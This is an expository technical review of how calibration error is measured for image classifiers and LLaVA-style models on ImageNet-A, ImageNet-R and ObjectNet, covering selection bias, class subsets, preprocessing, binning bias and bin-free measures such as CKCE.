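Many recent multimodal systems answer questions about an image in text instead of comparing the image with a list of names. LLaVA, for example, feeds the output of a CLIP-style image encoder into a large language model, which writes the answer. There are several ways to measure such a model's confidence, including the probability it assigns to the first word or letter of its answer and the percentage it gives when asked how sure it is. These measures can disagree, and their ECE can differ.

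In the follow-up study, Tu and colleagues tested six LLaVA models for accuracy but not calibration. They used ImageNet-D, a set of difficult pictures generated with a text-to-image model. Each question offered the true class and the three wrong classes that another model had scored highest. On the "material" part of the set, a CLIP ViT-L/14 was 92% accurate when the wrong classes came from a ResNet-50, but only 14% accurate when they came from that same CLIP model, well below the 25% expected from guessing. A LLaVA model with the same image encoder and the Vicuna language model was 45% accurate on the CLIP-selected classes.

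Temperature scaling can't fully correct CLIP's overconfidence on these questions. With four options, the highest probability is at least 25% at any temperature, so CLIP stays overconfident by at least 11 points unless its answers change. Calibration error on questions chosen because a model fails them partly reflects how they were chosen. ImageNet-A involves a weaker version of this selection, since Hendrycks and colleagues kept only photographs that ResNet-50 models got wrong.

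LLaVA and CLIP use the same encoder, so the LLaVA results suggest that a language model can recover answers that CLIP's own matching misses. But when the wrong options were easy for CLIP, adding a language model brought no consistent gain and sometimes lowered accuracy. Accuracy alone can't show whether the probability of the answer letter would warn a user in these cases.

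## How the choice of images, classes and estimator changes the verdict

If researchers choose test images because a model misclassifies them, that model will look badly calibrated on those images, however well calibrated it is on others. ImageNet-A's images were selected this way using ResNet-50. Other measurement choices can also change ECE by as much as it differs between model families: which classes the model chooses among, how the images are resized, which released weights are used for a named model, and how many bins the error calculation uses.

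### Keeping only a model's mistakes

Suppose a perfectly calibrated classifier labels 1,000 images at 90% confidence and 1,000 at 50%. It makes 100 mistakes in the first group and 500 in the second. If a researcher keeps only the 600 mistakes as a test set, the classifier's accuracy on it is zero, so the gap in each bin equals the bin's confidence. The same classifier's ECE rises from zero to the average confidence, (100 × 0.9 + 500 × 0.5) / 600, or about 57%.

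When a model is tested only on its own mistakes, ECE mostly measures how confident it is when it is wrong. This applies to the ECE near 50% for ResNet-50 on ImageNet-A. Hendrycks and colleagues filtered out even the images that a ResNet-50 got right from only one of ten crops.

Other networks look more overconfident on ImageNet-A the more they share ResNet-50's mistakes. Suppose a second network labels 100 images with 80% confidence and gets 80 right, while ResNet-50 gets 30 of the same images wrong. If the two networks' mistakes are unrelated, the second network gets about 24 of those 30 right and stays calibrated on them. If all 20 of its mistakes are among the 30, it gets only 10 right, so its accuracy there is 33% and its ECE is 47%. A calibration ranking on ImageNet-A therefore depends partly on how much each model's mistakes overlap with ResNet-50's.

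Filtering for images that a classifier gets wrong doesn't account for all of ImageNet-A's difficulty. Hendrycks and colleagues compared image collections using the Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures the difference between the statistics of features that a network extracts from each collection. The distance was about 1 between ImageNet's validation and test sets, and about 50 between ImageNet-A and the validation set. ImageNet-A's photographs also come from different websites than ImageNet's, and the distance doesn't separate the effect of the source from that of the filter.

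Pinto and colleagues concluded that the way images were selected for ImageNet-A makes comparisons between ResNets and other architectures unfair. Their results are consistent with this. The ResNet BiT-R50x1 was 13 points less accurate than ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-A, but 3 points less accurate on ImageNet-R, which was not filtered against a network.

### Scoring over 200 classes or all 1,000

ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R each cover 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. An evaluator can apply softmax to the scores of all 1,000 classes or only to those of the 200 covered classes. In this invented example with four classes, only A and B belong to the test set, and A is the true class.

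| Class | Raw score | Probability, all four classes | Probability, A and B only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 32% | 73% |
| B | 1 | 12% | 27% |
| C | 2.5 | 52% | – |
| D | 0 | 4% | – |

With all four classes, the model wrongly answers C with 52% confidence. With only two classes, it correctly answers A with 73% confidence. If C's score were 1, the model would answer A in both cases, with 53% confidence for four classes and 73% for two.

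Deleting classes can't turn a right answer into a wrong one, because the true class is never deleted. So accuracy rises or stays the same, and confidence in any unchanged answer rises too. Whether ECE goes up or down depends on whether accuracy or confidence rises more, which can differ between models. A model that often confuses the 200 remaining classes with the 800 deleted ones gains the most accuracy.

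The choice of classes also affects temperature scaling. The temperature is normally fitted on ordinary ImageNet images using all 1,000 class scores. If the evaluator then removes 800 of those scores, the model's confidence in the remaining classes is higher than it would be with all 1,000. This may partly explain why recalibration made some models' calibration worse on ImageNet-A.

Minderer and colleagues used the 200 scores for both sets, as the people who built them did. Pinto's group and Hekler's group do not state which method they used, and Tu and colleagues do not state theirs in their main text. Pinto's group probably used 200, since their BiT-R50x1 scored 39.9% on ImageNet-R, close to the 37.2% that Basart recorded for another ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet-21K. Hekler's group has published its models' raw scores, so anyone can compute both versions for ImageNet-A.

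Mixing up class lists might also explain the strange failure-detection scores in Pinto's study. If the code that marked answers right or wrong compared predictions numbered from 1 to 1,000 with labels numbered from 1 to 200, only a few accidental matches would count as right. The ranking score would then vary widely from model to model, as it did on both 200-class sets. This is a guess that could be checked against the evaluation code.

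### Image preparation

In their main tests, Pinto and colleagues prepared every image by resizing it to 256 × 256 pixels, cropping it to the central 224 × 224 and normalising the colour values with ImageNet's averages. They then repeated the tests with the preparation recommended for each model by timm, the public library that supplied the models. The table gives accuracy, then ECE, in percent.

| Model | Preparation | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R |
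|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT-R50x1 | standard | 74.0, 3.5 | 11.0, 42.9 | 39.9, 15.5 |
| BiT-R50x1 | recommended | 80.1, 1.6 | 26.9, 19.7 | 39.0, 10.0 |
| BiT-R152x4 | standard | 78.2, 9.4 | 30.8, 29.9 | 47.6, 15.3 |
| BiT-R152x4 | recommended | 84.5, 6.3 | 58.5, 12.2 | 54.1, 11.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | standard | 78.0, 1.4 | 24.2, 22.9 | 43.2, 5.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | recommended | 77.9, 1.4 | 23.3, 23.5 | 43.1, 5.3 |

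Both rows for each model use the same weights. For BiT-R50x1, the recommended preparation cut ECE on ImageNet-A by more than half and raised accuracy by 16 points. (The paper's text gives the new accuracy as 38.98%, but that is the ImageNet-R figure. The table lists 26.89% for ImageNet-A.) If the model was overconfident in every bin, its average confidence fell from about 54% to 47%, so about two thirds of the improvement in ECE came from higher accuracy and the rest from lower confidence. On ImageNet-R, ECE dropped by 5.5 points although accuracy fell slightly, so the whole improvement came from confidence.

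With standard image preparation, ViT-B/16 is more accurate than BiT-R50x1 on ImageNet-A and has a much lower ECE. With the recommended preparation, BiT-R50x1 does better on both measures. The transformer keeps a clear lead in calibration on ImageNet-R, which suggests that ImageNet-A's filter made ResNets look worse on that dataset than they are. Pinto and colleagues similarly found that changing the preparation at test time was enough to weaken the filter considerably for ResNet-like networks.

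The main results use the standard preparation so that every model goes through the same procedure, and because tuning it for each model would have needed a separate set of images to avoid fitting the test set. That is reasonable if someone has to search for the best settings, but the recommended settings come with the models, and a user who downloads BiT would normally apply them. The rows with the recommended settings are therefore the better guide to how far to trust a released model. The conclusions about ConvNeXt, ViT and Swin stay the same in those rows, since the accuracy and ECE of these models hardly changed.

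### Two ECEs for ConvNeXt-B

Pinto and colleagues measured an ECE of 2.9% for ConvNeXt-B on ordinary ImageNet images, while Hekler and colleagues measured 9.4%. Both groups used a timm model pretrained on ImageNet-21K (which Hekler's group calls ImageNet-22K) and fine-tuned on ImageNet.

Hekler's group probably tested a different set of weights from Pinto's and Vishniakov's groups, or the same weights with different image preparation. Its model scored 86.2% accuracy, against 85.5% in both of the other studies. Hekler's group left out a random tenth of the validation set, but that would typically change accuracy by only about 0.05 points. The binning method can't explain the gap either, because Hekler's group used 15 bins with equal numbers of predictions, and Pinto's group also reported a version with equal-sized bins, which gave 2.8%. Vishniakov's group measured an ECE of 2.5%.

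Hekler's group found its ConvNeXt underconfident, so the model's average confidence was about 77%. Pinto's ConvNeXt must have averaged at least 82%. timm offers several versions of ConvNeXt-B, and Hekler's group doesn't name the exact file it downloaded, though its public code should show which version it used. Pinto's group tested three versions: one fine-tuned on 224-pixel images, one fine-tuned on 384-pixel images and one without ImageNet-21K pretraining. None of these had an ECE above 3.4% on ordinary images.

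A difference in training could easily produce such a gap. In 2021, Minderer and colleagues found that EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, the only family in their study trained with label smoothing, was strongly underconfident. Its ECE fell as ImageNet-C images became more corrupted, a pattern Hekler's group later found in ConvNeXt. After temperature scaling, its ECE rose with corruption, as it did for every other family. Minderer's group argued that such a model is suited to one level of shift rather than better calibrated in general.

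The difference between the two ConvNeXts changes which architecture seems to improve under shift. In Pinto's results, ConvNeXt-B had the same ECE on ImageNet-V2 as on ordinary images, 2.9%, while Swin-B's fell from 8.4% to 4.9% and Swin-L's from 5.5% to 3.0%. In Hekler's results, ConvNeXt's ECE fell on ImageNet-V2 and Swin's rose. Pinto's Swin was pretrained on ImageNet-21K, but Hekler's was not. So the drop in ECE depends on the particular released weights, and neither study can attribute it to an architecture.

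The reported ECE of ViT-B/16 also differs between studies. Three versions with the same pretraining data had ECEs of 1.4% in the study by Pinto's group, 3.8% in the one by Hekler's group and 4.3% in the one by Vishniakov's group.

### Why binned ECE is biased

Even with fixed weights and images, the usual estimate of ECE is wrong in two opposite ways.

Binning makes the estimate of calibration error too low. If half the predictions in a bin are overconfident by 5 points and the other half are underconfident by 5, the bin's average gap is zero. More of these errors cancel out in wider bins.

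Chance makes it too high. The accuracy in a bin comes from a limited number of images and will differ a little from the model's true accuracy there. Because ECE takes the absolute value of each gap, chance differences in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling. For a perfectly calibrated model, with $p$ the true accuracy in a bin of $n_i$ images, the average size of the chance gap is about

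$$0.8 \times \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n_i}}$$

The next table uses this formula to calculate the ECE that chance alone would produce for a perfectly calibrated model, assuming that every bin has the same accuracy and the same number of images. The sample size of 40,000 matches the part of the validation set that Minderer and colleagues tested on, and 7,500 matches ImageNet-A.

| Test images | Bins | 50% accurate | 75% accurate | 95% accurate |
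|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 15 | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| 40,000 | 100 | 2.0% | 1.7% | 0.9% |
| 7,500 | 15 | 1.8% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| 7,500 | 100 | 4.6% | 4.0% | 2.0% |

Chance variation inflates the measured ECE less when the true calibration error is large. If a bin's true gap is much larger than the chance variation, chance is as likely to shrink the measured gap as to enlarge it. An ECE of 20% on ImageNet-A is hardly affected, while an ECE of 2% may be mostly noise. The ECEs of 2.2% and 2.5% that Sharifdeen's group reported for prompt-tuned CLIP on ImageNet-A are in that lower range.

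The bias also depends on accuracy, since $p(1-p)$ is largest at 50% and shrinks towards 100%. Minderer and colleagues proved this for a version of ECE that squares the gaps. With $n$ test images in $M$ bins, accuracy $\alpha_i$ in bin $i$, and $\delta_i$ for the average confidence of its right answers minus that of its wrong ones, the bias is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\Bigl[\alpha_i(1-\alpha_i)(1-2\delta_i) + \text{Var}(C \mid B_i)\Bigr]$$

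The stated result has $1-\delta_i$, but the derivation gives the correct factor, $1-2\delta_i$. In a narrow bin, all the confidences are close together, so $\delta_i$ and the variance almost vanish, leaving $\alpha_i(1-\alpha_i)$. The sum has one such term per bin, so the bias grows with the number of bins. Above 50% accuracy, the bias shrinks as accuracy rises.

Minderer and colleagues showed that the number of bins used to estimate ECE can reverse a comparison between models. They tested BiT models that differed in size, amount of pretraining data and length of pretraining. After temperature scaling, ECE varied almost linearly with classification error. For the same models and images, it rose with error under some numbers of bins, making the more accurate models look better calibrated, and fell under others, making them look worse. The formula for the estimator's bias implies that larger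 numbers of bins favour accurate models, because the extra bias falls mostly on less accurate ones.

The number of bins matters most when the differences between models are small. After temperature scaling, the ECEs of the BiT models ranged from about 1.8% to 3.1%. Minderer's group used 100 bins in its main results, and with that many bins, chance alone can produce differences of nearly a percentage point between models of unequal accuracy. Other versions of ECE sometimes changed the ranking by calibration, but rarely changed which models were Pareto-optimal.

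Hekler and colleagues repeated their comparison with 25 and 50 bins and with measures that give large gaps more weight, and accuracy and calibration were still inversely related. This is unsurprising, since the difference between 9.4% and 3.8% is far larger than the estimator's bias. Their result depends much more on the choice of weights than on the choice of bins.

### Measures without bins

The Brier score and negative log-likelihood are averages of one number per image, so they need no bins and avoid both kinds of bias. But they reward accuracy as well as calibration, and they can rank models differently from ECE and from each other.

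| Model | Accuracy | Confidence in every answer | ECE | Brier score | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60% | 60% | 0% | 0.240 | 0.673 |
| Y | 80% | 99% | 19% | 0.196 | 0.929 |

The overconfident model, Y, has the better Brier score because it is right more often. It has the worse negative log-likelihood because each wrong answer at 99% confidence has a loss of 4.6, compared with 0.9 for a wrong answer from X. Someone who has to act on every answer would prefer Y, but X would be safer for someone who multiplies the probabilities by the harm an error would do.

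On real models the measures mostly agree. Minderer and colleagues found that the largest MLP-Mixer and ViT models stayed Pareto-optimal in most cases when they replaced ECE with either score. But both scores correlate strongly with accuracy, so this agreement is less independent evidence than it seems.

A newer alternative drops bins but still tries to measure calibration alone. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* introduces the conditional kernel calibration error, or CKCE. It tests strong calibration, which concerns the whole list of probabilities instead of only the top one. Among all images for which the model predicts the list $q$, class $i$ should be the true class a share $q^{(i)}$ of the time:

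$$\mathbb{P}(Y = i \mid f(X) = q) = q^{(i)} \quad \text{for every class } i$$

Hardly any two images receive exactly the same list, so the method pools images with similar ones. A kernel, a function that scores how alike two things are, does the pooling. For two lists $p$ and $q$, the kernel is

$$k(p,q) = p^\top q + \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert p-q\rVert^2}{2\gamma^2}\right)$$

where $\gamma$ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. From this, the method estimates two mappings. $\mathcal{C}_{Y|Q}$ takes a predicted list to the classes that actually occur, and $\mathcal{C}_{Z|Q}$ takes it to the classes that would occur if the model's probabilities were right. CKCE is the squared distance between the two:

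$$\text{CKCE} = \lVert \mathcal{C}_{Y|Q} - \mathcal{C}_{Z|Q} \rVert_{HS}^2$$

The subscript stands for the Hilbert–Schmidt norm, which generalizes the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries to such mappings. A value of zero means the model is strongly calibrated.

The main argument for CKCE is that ECE depends on how often a model uses each level of confidence. Suppose two models are both right 80% of the time at 90% confidence and 50% of the time at 50% confidence. If one gives 90% confidence to 900 of 1,000 images and the other to 100, with 50% for the rest, their ECEs are 9% and 1%, even though they are equally accurate at each confidence level. An earlier kernel measure from 2021, which compares joint distributions of predictions and labels, has the same weakness. CKCE compares the distributions of labels given each prediction, so it is less sensitive to how often each prediction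 occurs.

ECE weights each confidence level by how often the model uses it. Harder images usually produce fewer confident answers, so ECE can change under distribution shift even if answers given with 90% confidence are still right 80% of the time. This dependence on frequency is a fault only for some purposes, because a user who acts on all the model's answers faces a larger total error when overconfident answers are more common.

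CKCE requires choosing $\gamma$ and a smoothing parameter, and different settings could change the result much as different bins do. With 1,000 classes, few images have similar lists, so the estimate relies heavily on smoothing. The exact calculation also inverts a matrix with one row per image, although approximations reduce the computation. CKCE doesn't show whether a model is over- or underconfident, and it isn't a percentage that a user can interpret directly. None of the studies of ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R described above used it.

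### Calibration on ObjectNet

ObjectNet would avoid several of these problems, because nobody used a network to filter its photographs and they are less likely than web pictures to appear in a model's training data. But there is almost no published evidence about calibration on it.

Tu and colleagues list ObjectNet among their six shifted test sets, but their main calibration figure shows only ImageNet, ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. Their follow-up averages over test sets that include ObjectNet. If it weights seven test sets equally, an ECE 7 points higher on ObjectNet would raise the average by only 1 point, so an average of 5% doesn't show whether calibration on ObjectNet is good or poor.

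The other large comparisons don't report calibration on ObjectNet. Minderer et al., Pinto et al. and Hekler et al. didn't use the dataset, Tran et al. left it out of their calibration results, and Djolonga et al. reported only accuracy on it. *Know When to Abstain* tests CLIP and EVA on ObjectNet but measures ranking, not calibration.

None of these studies gives an ECE for any model on ObjectNet alone, and estimating one from ImageNet-A or ImageNet-R results would be unsafe because the datasets differ in kind. ImageNet-R's drawings change how an object looks, ImageNet-A selects images that classifiers get wrong, and ObjectNet changes pose, viewpoint and background. Swin-B's ECE was four times as high on ImageNet-A as on ImageNet-R, so calibration under one kind of shift does not reliably predict calibration under another, even for the same weights.

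Calibration on ObjectNet could be measured with existing resources, since the images and most of the models are public. The evaluator would have to state whether models choose among only the 113 classes that overlap with ImageNet or among all 1,000 ImageNet classes. This choice matters even more here than for the 200 classes of ImageNet-A or ImageNet-R. With about 18,600 usable images and 15 equal bins, a perfectly calibrated model with 75% accuracy would have an ECE of about 1% by chance, which is low enough to detect errors of the size reported on ImageNet-A. Any temperature would have to be fitted on other images, because ObjectNet's licence forbids fitting one on ObjectNet images.
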